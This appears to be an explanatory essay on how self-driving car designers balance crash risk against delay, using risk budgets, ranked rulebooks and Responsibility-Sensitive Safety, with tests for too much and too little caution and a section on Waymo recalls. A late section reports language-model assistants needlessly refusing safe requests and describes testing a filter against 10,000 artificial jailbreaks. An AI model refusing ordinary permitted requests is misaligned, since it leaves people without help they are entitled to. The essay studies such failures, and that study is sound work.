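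At the 9-second setting in light traffic, allowing one more crash per ten million turns would cut the average wait by 0.44 seconds. Over ten million turns, that saves 4.4 million seconds, or about 1,200 hours, for each extra crash. At $25 an hour, the implied price of a crash is about $30,000, which is why the weighted sum with that price gave the same gap. In heavy traffic, the same limit implies a saving of about 8,600 hours per extra crash, or $215,000. A fixed limit keeps the risk of each turn constant but lets the implied price vary between junctions, while under a fixed price the risk varies instead. Designers should calculate λ for each junction, because the car might do better to take another route where the value is unusually high.

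The scope of the budget matters as much as its size. If one budget covers the average of all the fleet's turns, the optimiser will allow more risk where a little extra saves the most time. It will accept shorter gaps at busy junctions and longer ones at quiet junctions until λ is the same everywhere, as if the designer had fixed λ directly. People who use the busy junctions then bear more of the risk. A separate limit on every turn prevents this.

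A limit on average risk can also allow a few very dangerous choices. A car could meet a limit of one crash per million turns by taking almost no risk on 99 of every 100 turns and a risk of 100 per million on the other. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that methods which constrain only the expected cost can leave unsafe states too likely. They add a short-term constraint to the long-term one.

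*RADIUS* (2023) tested a planner on 100 random simulated left turns across two oncoming lanes, with risk thresholds from 1 to 50 percent. The turns took less time as the threshold rose, because the car used tighter gaps. Even the lowest threshold is far too high for a real road, so the experiment shows the expected trade-off between risk and delay but not where to set the limit.

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) used a risk bound of 0.1 percent and reports that its planner found safe plans in every case. A car that made ten turns a day, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a crash, would crash once every 100 days on average. A designer should convert any limit per manoeuvre into crashes per year before approving it.

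An operator can also limit something easier to count than harm. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) caps the number of left turns a fleet may make, and calculates how much demand and profit the operator would lose on each day of a month. Anyone can check such a limit, and it doesn't depend on the car's estimate of risk. However, a turn across an empty road counts the same as one across heavy traffic, and the detours that replace left turns have their own risks.

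*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) connects the weighted sum and the risk budget through a theorem about penalties. Instead of charging for all harm, the designer charges a fixed penalty κ only for harm above the limit:

minimise f(x) + κ · max{0, g(x)}

Here f(x) is the cost of the task, such as delay, and g(x) is the amount by which harm exceeds the limit. By the theorem, if κ is at least as large as the best multiplier, this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The designer can therefore set κ higher than necessary without making the car overcautious. With a limit of one crash per million turns and κ at $300,000 per crash, the car still waits 9 seconds in light or heavy traffic. Under an ordinary weighted sum, a price of $300,000 per crash would make it wait 11 seconds in light traffic. A fixed penalty also avoids learning the multiplier during training, a process *SafeRL-Kit* describes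 as prone to oscillation.

### Ranked rules

Designers who don't want to trade lives against minutes can rank their aims instead. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, did this. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better.

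Designers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other, or give them equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. When every rule has its own rank, outcomes are sorted in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. For instance, if avoiding collisions ranks above staying within the lane, a car will cross any number of lines, even double ones, to avoid an obstacle.

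For the left turn, suppose the designer ranks estimated risk H first and waiting time W second. Option x then beats option y if

H(x) < H(y), or H(x) = H(y) and W(x) < W(y)

Waiting time counts only when two plans have exactly equal risk. The car estimates risk to many decimal places, so two different plans almost never tie. It therefore picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, and the specification's mention of usability has almost no effect on its behaviour. It chooses a 13-second gap over an 11-second gap, which adds 20 seconds to each turn in light traffic to prevent one crash in every 11 million turns. By the same rule, it chooses 15 seconds over 13, and it would choose never turning over any gap.

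The examples in Censi and colleagues avoid this problem because their rules score outcomes that have already happened. Two drives without a collision both score exactly zero on the collision rule, so the lower rules decide between them. A planner has to choose before it knows the outcome. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends the method to this situation by giving each rule a threshold γ and scoring only the excess:

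excess risk = max(risk − γ, 0)

Every option at or below the threshold γ scores zero on risk. If γ is one crash per million turns, the 9-, 11- and 13-second gaps tie, and the system chooses the 9-second gap because it has the shortest wait. Every rule except the lowest-ranked needs a similar tolerance, or it will also prevent the rules below it from affecting the choice.

With only these two rules, ranking gives the same result as a risk budget unless no option meets the limit. Suppose the car is halfway across the junction when a speeding vehicle comes into view, and every available action carries more than a one-in-a-million risk. The risk-budget problem then has no solution, so the designer must add a fallback. A ranked system picks the action that exceeds the limit by the least. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave infeasibility out of their formalism, because a car in danger still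 has to choose the least bad option.

The tolerance has to be a fixed threshold. If two risks instead count as equal whenever they differ by less than some margin, the preferences can form a circle. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 per million and three plans have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 per million and waits of 30, 20 and 10 seconds. The second plan beats the first because it is faster, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it is safer by more than the margin. No plan is best, and the car's choice may depend on the order in which it compares them. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds rule out such circles.

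Pass-or-fail rules also create ties. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If a car has to exceed the limit, a pass-or-fail rule scores a small breach the same as a large one. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses pass-or-fail rules but also measures how far a path is from passing or failing. Excess risk combines the two approaches, since it is flat below the threshold and increases beyond it.

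How the designer measures risk can also change the ranking. Wongpiromsarn describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone steps into the road. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 percent, because some people take this as a sign that they can cross. Slowing reduces the speed of any impact from 15 to about 13 metres per second, but it raises the expected harm, measured as impact speed squared, almost eightfold. A car designed to minimise average harm would therefore keep its speed rather than slow gently, while one designed to minimise worst-case harm would slow.

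In the same example, the car could avoid any collision by braking hard to a stop, which is uncomfortable and holds up traffic, or by moving a metre sideways, which takes it out of its lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every measure and threshold. The thresholds can therefore affect the choice as much as the order of priority does.

A ranking can also include harm to people outside the car. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a highway merge with separate rules for collisions, braking by the vehicle behind, following distance and comfort. Each rule measures risk as the average of its worst outcomes. In a left turn, a similar rule could limit how hard the oncoming driver has to brake.

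### Limits on reasonable behaviour

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, limits a car's behaviour rather than its estimated risk. It formalises five rules of ordinary driving. A car must not hit the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

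Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject absolute safety, the requirement that an action can never lead to an accident, because no car in traffic can meet it. A blocked view makes safety even harder to guarantee. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers an unprotected left turn in which an oncoming vehicle may be just out of sight, 12 metres from the point of conflict. Even if its driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, the turning car can guarantee safety only if oncoming traffic travels at 17 mph or less. Vehicles with the right of way usually go faster, so a car that needed a guarantee could never turn there.

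RSS replaces absolute safety with the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others. The car must never cause an accident, and it must allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the rules to produce a "useful" policy, one agile enough not to confuse other drivers or block traffic. Usability therefore affects which assumptions count as reasonable, but is not a term in a score.

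Oncoming traffic has priority over a car turning left, but RSS doesn't require the car to wait for an empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car without priority at a T-junction should be able to enter if the vehicle on the main road can still stop in time, which they call crucial in dense traffic. The same reasoning can apply to the left turn. Suppose an oncoming driver at 20 metres per second takes a second to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The driver needs about 88 metres to stop, and a 5-second gap leaves 100 metres, so the driver can stop in time.

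RSS would therefore permit every gap in the table, including the one with 100 crashes per million turns. Those crashes happen when someone breaks its assumptions, for example by looking at a phone for three seconds. RSS rules out unreasonable turns, but the designer still needs a price, a budget or a ranking to choose among the rest.

### What the RSS assumptions do to traffic

The assumptions also determine how many cars a road can carry. The RSS formula for the minimum following distance, given earlier, depends on the two cars' speeds and on four assumptions: the rear car's response time ρ, its acceleration a during that time, its braking b afterwards, and the front car's hardest braking B. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the formula's proof, following Mobileye's original outline, and quotes an example set of values. The table compares these with a more permissive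 and a more cautious set for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumptions | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 22 m | 2,670 |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34 m | 1,840 |
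| Cautious | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 65 m | 1,020 |

The cautious set cuts capacity by more than 60 percent, although none of its values looks extreme. Most of the increase in distance comes from two assumptions. Starting from the permissive set, reducing b from 6 to 4 m/s² adds 18 metres, and raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 second adds 14. Changing either of the other two assumptions adds less than 3 metres.

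Hasuo describes b as the hardest comfortable braking, so a maker who promises passengers gentler braking has to leave longer gaps. A shorter response time reduces the gap without harsher braking. Hasuo also warns that the braking RSS requires in a dangerous situation can be quite harsh, so a car should plan ahead to avoid triggering it often.

Real traffic gives a rough check on these values. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) analysed automated cars at four intersections and on a freeway in Washington, DC. Most followed the vehicle ahead by 1 to 3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the gaps in the table correspond to 1.1, 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, so the cautious set would keep cars further apart than most cars in the data.

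This comparison describes what cars do without establishing what is reasonable. To calibrate B, researchers would have to measure how often drivers brake harder than each candidate value, then estimate how much allowing for that value would reduce crashes and capacity. A regulator could then weigh both effects when choosing a value. Hasuo notes that work on IEEE 2846, an engineering standard for automated driving, has drawn on RSS.

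Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, criticise the rules themselves. They translated part of RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to work out its implications. RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and they showed that it allows a car to facilitate an accident. They conclude that the rules need further refinement. Their result shows that sensible rules can have consequences their designers didn't intend, though it doesn't show that cars using RSS cause more crashes.

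Another difficulty is that RSS defines safety through responsibility. Its proof shows that no collision will happen if everyone follows the rules. When someone doesn't, RSS helps establish who was at fault, which is useful to courts and insurers but doesn't reduce the harm. Censi and colleagues show how to express this idea in a rulebook, by giving a higher priority to avoiding collisions that the car causes than to avoiding collisions that others cause. In their example, a car that can't stop hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle.

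That is probably also the less harmful choice. But if the ranking considered only fault, the car would accept a serious crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a scrape itself. RSS partly guards against this by requiring a car to avoid any crash it can without causing another. A designer could go further by ranking serious injury above fault.

### Moving along the frontier or reaching it

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. All five gap settings in the left-turn table are on it, because each shorter wait comes with a higher risk. Changing the price, the budget or the tolerance moves the car from one setting on the frontier to another.

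A car can also be below the frontier. Suppose a car waits 25 seconds on average in light traffic and crashes once per million turns. The 9-second setting has the same risk but an average wait of only 16 seconds, so the car waits nine seconds longer without being any safer. Lowering the penalty for a crash will shorten the wait but add risk, whereas better software could shorten it without adding risk.

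Better perception and prediction can also move the frontier. Suppose the car learns to recognise distracted oncoming drivers, and this halves the risk at every gap. It can keep the 9-second setting and halve its crashes, or accept gaps of 8.4 seconds and wait 13 seconds with the same risk as before. A setting of 8.7 seconds reduces both waiting and crashes, to an average wait of 15 seconds and 0.7 crashes per million turns.

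Experiments suggest that some planners could improve in this way. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested several on left turns across dense simulated traffic. The paper's own planner made small moves to test whether an oncoming driver would yield. In 20 runs, it had no collisions and one deadlock, the lowest rates of both among the planners tested. One of the others deadlocked in situations the new planner could resolve, and another waited unnecessarily.

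With only 20 runs, however, the true collision rate could be as high as 14 percent. Testing whether an oncoming driver will yield may also make that driver slow down. The planner in the 2019 experiment saved time more simply, by detecting sooner that an oncoming car was already slowing down.

Elayan and Kontar looked for the frontier in real driving. They scored each moment for safety, efficiency and what they call interaction, measured by how smoothly the car moved and braked. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were on the frontier. The average distance from it was largest for interaction, which they conclude has the most room for improvement.

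The 0.23 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. It implies about 18,700 moments. If each had received three independent random scores, about 55 would have been on the frontier by chance. The comparison also mixes situations, so a car on a clear road can outscore one in a crowded intersection without driving any better. To find out whether a car is below the frontier, engineers should run two versions of the software at the same junctions and in the same traffic, each at several settings. If one version has shorter waits and fewer crashes, the other is below the frontier.

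The shape of the frontier can also affect how the objective should be written. Suppose a car has three possible policies, with waits of 10, 16 and 20 seconds and risks of 10, 6 and 0 per million. None is better than another on both measures, but no weighted sum of wait and risk will select the middle one. If the weight on risk is high enough for the middle policy to beat the first, the third is better still. Minimising the wait with risk capped at 6 per million does select the middle policy. A designer who tries many weights and sees the car jump from one extreme to the other should try a cap on risk instead.

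### Choosing a form

Designers can combine these forms. A car might use RSS to exclude unreasonable actions, a budget to limit the remaining risk of each turn, and a weighted sum to balance waiting against comfort. But a limit on risk depends on an accurate estimate. If the car underestimates risk tenfold, a limit of one crash per million turns allows ten. RSS relies on correct measurements of position and speed, and none of the forms can make up for software that fails to recognise a closed lane, as happened before the 2026 freeway recall.

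| Form | What it needs | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A price for each kind of harm and delay | The price is wrong, or crashes are too rare to learn from | Gaps shrink as traffic grows, or the car waits through gaps that most drivers would take |
| Risk budget | A limit, the unit it applies to, and accurate risk estimates | An average hides dangerous choices, or no action meets the limit | Near misses cluster at a few junctions, or the planner returns no plan |
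| Ranked rules | An order of priority, and a tolerance for every rule except the lowest | Exact ties never occur, so lower rules never count | Engineers change a lower rule and the car drives exactly as before |
| RSS | Agreed assumptions about how other people drive | The assumptions are too strict, or other people break them | Long following gaps and refused turns, or repeated crashes in which the car was not at fault |

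## Testing for too much and too little caution, before and after release

Safety tests for autonomous cars usually check whether the car hit anything, so an overcautious car can pass easily. If the task is to join a roundabout, the car can wait at the entrance until every other vehicle has gone. It passes because it hit nothing, even though it never entered the roundabout.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "no collision" as the pass mark, but also grades the car's safety margins and checks whether it braked too little or too much. A margin counts as a fault if it is too thin or too wide. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian can make people hesitate to cross, even if it stops in time. A car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect slows traffic, and the driver behind may hit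 it.

### How one car scored

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, reports a trial of the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. Most of the testing took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers chose 14 competencies, such as turning left across traffic or responding to a car that cuts in, and ran 783 cases three times each. For most competencies, they worked out how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a crash, and compared this with recordings of human drivers. They left out cases where a crash was unavoidable and cases that needed almost no response.

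Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies, meaning that it completed every run of those six without a collision. Each collision-free run was graded as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. The table gives percentages of runs for eight of the competencies. The grades describe the car's approach unless the row names another phase.

| Situation | Collision | Aggressive or assertive | Normal | Conservative or ultra-conservative |
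|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 17 | 2 | 81 |
| Following a car (steady speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 0 | 66 | 0 | 34 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk (moving off afterwards) | 0 | 5 | 25 | 71 |
| Unprotected left turn | 3 | 18 | 10 | 69 |
| Vehicle merges into the roundabout | 46 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 71 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
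| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The same software was too cautious in some situations and not nearly cautious enough in others. It never steered away from an oncoming car in its lane. In 273 runs involving left turns, it kept an unusually wide margin 69 percent of the time but crashed seven times.

Liu and colleagues also had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of the simulated track in mixed traffic. Dangerous moments are rare, so the simulator made them more frequent and gave each resulting crash less weight. For instance, if it made a reckless merge 1,000 times as common as in real life, a crash caused by that merge would count as a thousandth of a crash. By this estimate, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles despite its wide margins, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

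The cut-in test shows how braking about equally hard every time can lead to both too much and too little caution. Avoiding a collision required braking at between 0.11 and 4.88 m/s², depending on the run, but the car's average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run. That was too hard for most of the cut-ins and less than half of what the most dangerous one required. Autoware avoided a collision in that run, but the gap shrank to a fifth of its original length. An engineer who knew only that the car over-reacted in 81 percent of runs might make it brake more gently everywhere instead of matching its braking to the hazard, and that could turn the dangerous run into a crash.

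The over-reaction must have come from prediction or planning rather than detection, because the researchers gave the software the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Liu and colleagues traced one needless stop to prediction. The car had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection for a vehicle on the cross street, because its prediction software didn't account for the red light facing that vehicle. In a separate test on the real track, a simulated vehicle did run a red light, and Autoware slowed down but still hit it.

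### What counts as normal

The 81 percent figure depends on how Liu and colleagues defined "normal". They graded cut-ins on three measures and based each run's overall grade on its worst measure. One of these was time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles kept their current speeds. They took the lowest value in each run, TTC, and compared it with two reference values:

score = (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC) / (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC₁.₅)

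TTC₀ is the lowest value the car would have reached with an instant reaction and a standard braking manoeuvre. TTC₁.₅ is the lowest value with a 1.5-second delay, which is typical of a surprised human driver. Scores from 0 to 1 are normal, and scores below −0.5 are ultra-conservative. For example, if TTC₀ is 4 seconds and TTC₁.₅ is 2 seconds, a run with a lowest TTC of 3 seconds scores 0.42 (normal), and a run with a lowest TTC of 8 seconds scores −1 (ultra-conservative).

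Autoware was conservative or ultra-conservative in 92 percent of cut-ins on this measure. The share was only 50 percent when the researchers measured how much of the original gap the car kept, and zero when they measured how long it took to regain its speed. The median run kept 60 percent of the gap, exactly the boundary they had set between normal and conservative, so a slightly different boundary would have changed the grade of many runs.

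The researchers took some boundaries from human driving data and others from rules and standards. They set the rest by judgement and call these "engineering calibrations". They class a time gap of 0.9 to 2.2 seconds behind the car in front as normal, a range that covers common cruise-control settings and an average of 1.42 seconds observed on highways. They class anything over 3 seconds as ultra-conservative, although driving manuals recommend 3 seconds. For stopping position at a red light, they class half a metre before the line as conservative and a metre past it as normal.

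Some results don't depend on the exact boundary. At a steady speed, Autoware stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind the car in front in every run, with a median gap of 8.5 seconds. If every car kept that median gap at 8.3 metres per second, Autoware's speed on an empty road, a lane would carry about 400 cars an hour, compared with almost 1,300 at a gap of 2.2 seconds.

The test also missed one form of overcaution, braking hard whenever someone changes lanes far ahead, because the researchers chose only cut-ins that they expected to require at least 0.27 m/s² of braking. A test for overcaution needs many scenes that call for little or no response.

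Human driving is a reasonable standard for judging whether a car is predictable, because the driver behind expects it to brake as a person would. It's a worse guide to how much risk to accept, because the recordings include people who follow too closely, and a car that reacts in a tenth of a second can safely follow at a distance that would be reckless for a person. Passengers may not want average driving either, since participants in Basu and colleagues' simulator study preferred a more defensive style than their own.

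### The careful and competent driver

British law compares self-driving cars with a good driver rather than an average one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. Ministers must write it with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads will be safer with them than without them. In June 2025, the Department for Transport called for evidence on what the principles should say.

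A careful and competent driver isn't drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so this standard is stricter than one based on recordings of ordinary traffic. Such a driver stops before the line at a red light, as British law requires, which would count as "conservative" on the Michigan scale. On a wet road, the Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least double the usual two-second gap. A four-second gap would count as ultra-conservative on the Michigan scale, though Liu and colleagues designed their test for fair weather.

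The British standard for human drivers also covers too much caution. Guidance for prosecutors lists driving unnecessarily slowly and braking without good cause as examples of driving without reasonable consideration for others. Examiners can fail a learner for undue hesitation.

The Act's safety aims don't include an equivalent limit for self-driving cars. A car that waits at every junction until the road is empty could easily be as safe as a careful driver. The aim of safer roads overall comes closer to the net safety effect, because it should include the crashes such a car causes among the people around it, but it still leaves out delay. To rule out overcaution, the principles would need a limit on delay, such as a maximum wait at a clear junction.

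### Needless refusals by language models

Developers of language-model assistants have the same testing problem. An assistant that refuses every request would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, therefore combines 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. An assistant that refuses everything gets all 250 safe requests wrong.

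In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for both too much and too little caution. The filter screens requests to Anthropic's assistant Claude and Claude's answers. An early version had withstood human attackers but refused too many harmless requests. They tested a revised version on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the filter to 4.4 percent with it. In a sample of real conversations, the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

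As with phantom braking, the practical effect depends on the base rate. Suppose 100 in every million conversations are jailbreak attempts like those in the test. The filter would stop about 82 more of them and, if the 0.38-point increase is real, refuse about 3,800 more ordinary requests. Refusing about 47 ordinary requests for each extra attack stopped is worthwhile if the attackers want help making chemical weapons, but not if they want rude jokes.

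An assistant can also give part of an answer, much as a car can slow down instead of stopping. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely could, rather than to choose between full compliance and refusal. Testers then have to judge how much useful information remains in the answer, because counting refusals would miss answers too vague to use.

### Waymo's corrections

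Waymo has had to correct its cars for both too much and too little caution. For years they were known for letting everyone else go first. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told her that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. The cars will now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck that is blocking the lane.

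One regular rider had avoided taking Waymos downtown, where she once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. After the change, she began using them there. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. These are only anecdotes, but the rider benefited from the change and the pedestrian didn't, so a company that counted only rides would miss the effect on the pedestrian.

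That autumn, Waymos also began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The cars had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature did not cause this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. A Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

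Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It updated its cars in November so that they would remain stopped for the bus, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. The citations may understate the problem, since a letter from NHTSA to the company mentions 19 incidents documented in Austin.

The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. The NTSB is investigating further incidents with Austin school buses in January 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was in place.

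Waymo's cars may have entered some freeway construction zones because they were avoiding other hazards. Waymo reported 13 cases from April and May 2026 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six of them, in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo blamed the Bay Area cases on "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", on failing to recognise the construction zone, or on both. Where prioritisation was at fault, making the cars more cautious about all hazards equally would not have helped, because they would still have put the other hazards first.

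In July Waymo told NHTSA that its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Passenger trips on freeways resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the latest incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the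 ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations.

Waymo filed another freeway recall on 19 November and said it was still working on the remedy. Freeway rides remain suspended, though Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The suspension prevents more incursions, but passengers have to take slower routes or travel some other way.

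A second recall filed that day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo had stopped for an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

There is no public evidence that the assertive driving caused these problems. Waymo didn't mention it in the school-bus filing or the June freeway filing, and the DMV didn't mention it when explaining the ban. Waymo was also adding cars, opening freeway routes and changing its prediction software over the same period. It could test whether the assertive driving was the cause by replaying the incidents in simulation with the older, more passive settings and everything else unchanged.

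Crash rates are a poor measure of these failures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites the company's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the school-bus violations in the 2025 filing and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 caused no collisions, so a test that checks only for collisions would have missed all of this recklessness, and it can miss overcaution too.

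### Changing the level of caution safely

Engineers can test for both too much and too little caution by using pairs of similar scenes that call for opposite responses, as *XSTest* does with requests.

| The car should wait or keep out | The car should proceed |
|---|---|
| A school bus has its red lights flashing | The same bus has switched its lights off |
| Cones close the car's lane | Cones line the shoulder beside an open lane |
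| An officer signals stop, then disappears behind a truck | The officer waves the car through |
| A driver on the cross street is about to run a red light | A driver on the cross street is slowing for a red light |

The car should get credit for a pair of scenes only if it handles both correctly. A car that always stops or always goes then scores zero. Autoware made both kinds of error with cross traffic, stopping for a vehicle that faced a red light and hitting one that ran a red light.

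Engineers should change one setting at a time and rerun every test after each change. The school-bus fault arose when Waymo combined an old feature with a new prediction method, so testing only how well the new method predicted movements could have missed it. If two changes must be released together, engineers should test four versions: the old software, the software with each change alone, and the software with both. A fault that appears only in the version with both changes comes from the combination.

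On the road, the company can try the change on a small part of the fleet first, after writing down what would end the trial. It might reverse a more assertive setting if hard braking by following drivers rises by 10 percent, or if even one of its cars passes a school bus whose lights are flashing. It should also state in advance how much waiting time the change must save to be worth keeping. Otherwise it can keep checking until the results look good. If a change has no effect and the company tests for one ten times during the trial, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 19 percent chance of seeing a "significant" effect at least once.

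A stopping rule also makes the response faster. Waymo's first known school-bus event was on 22 September 2025. Its safety committee approved the fix on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the event. Going back to the previous software after the first confirmed event could have ended the problem much sooner, if the older release had no worse faults.

Rare but severe failures need separate limits, because an average over all rides hides them. At half a million rides a week, the 11 closed-lane incidents come to about four per million rides. But most rides never go near a closed freeway lane, so the relevant figure is how often a car that encounters a closure enters the closed lane. A company can limit the acceptable risk per closure, and should not treat shorter waits elsewhere as compensation for exceeding that limit.

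To be 95 percent confident that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, engineers need to test it at about 3,000 different closures without a failure. The closures have to be different because cars running the same software tend to fail together. Seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three entered the same closure on 5 November. A test that sends 100 cars past one set of cones therefore provides much weaker evidence than one that sends a single car past 100 different sets. Engineers also need to count how often the car refuses an open lane beside roadworks, because a car that left the freeway at the first cone would pass the closure test.
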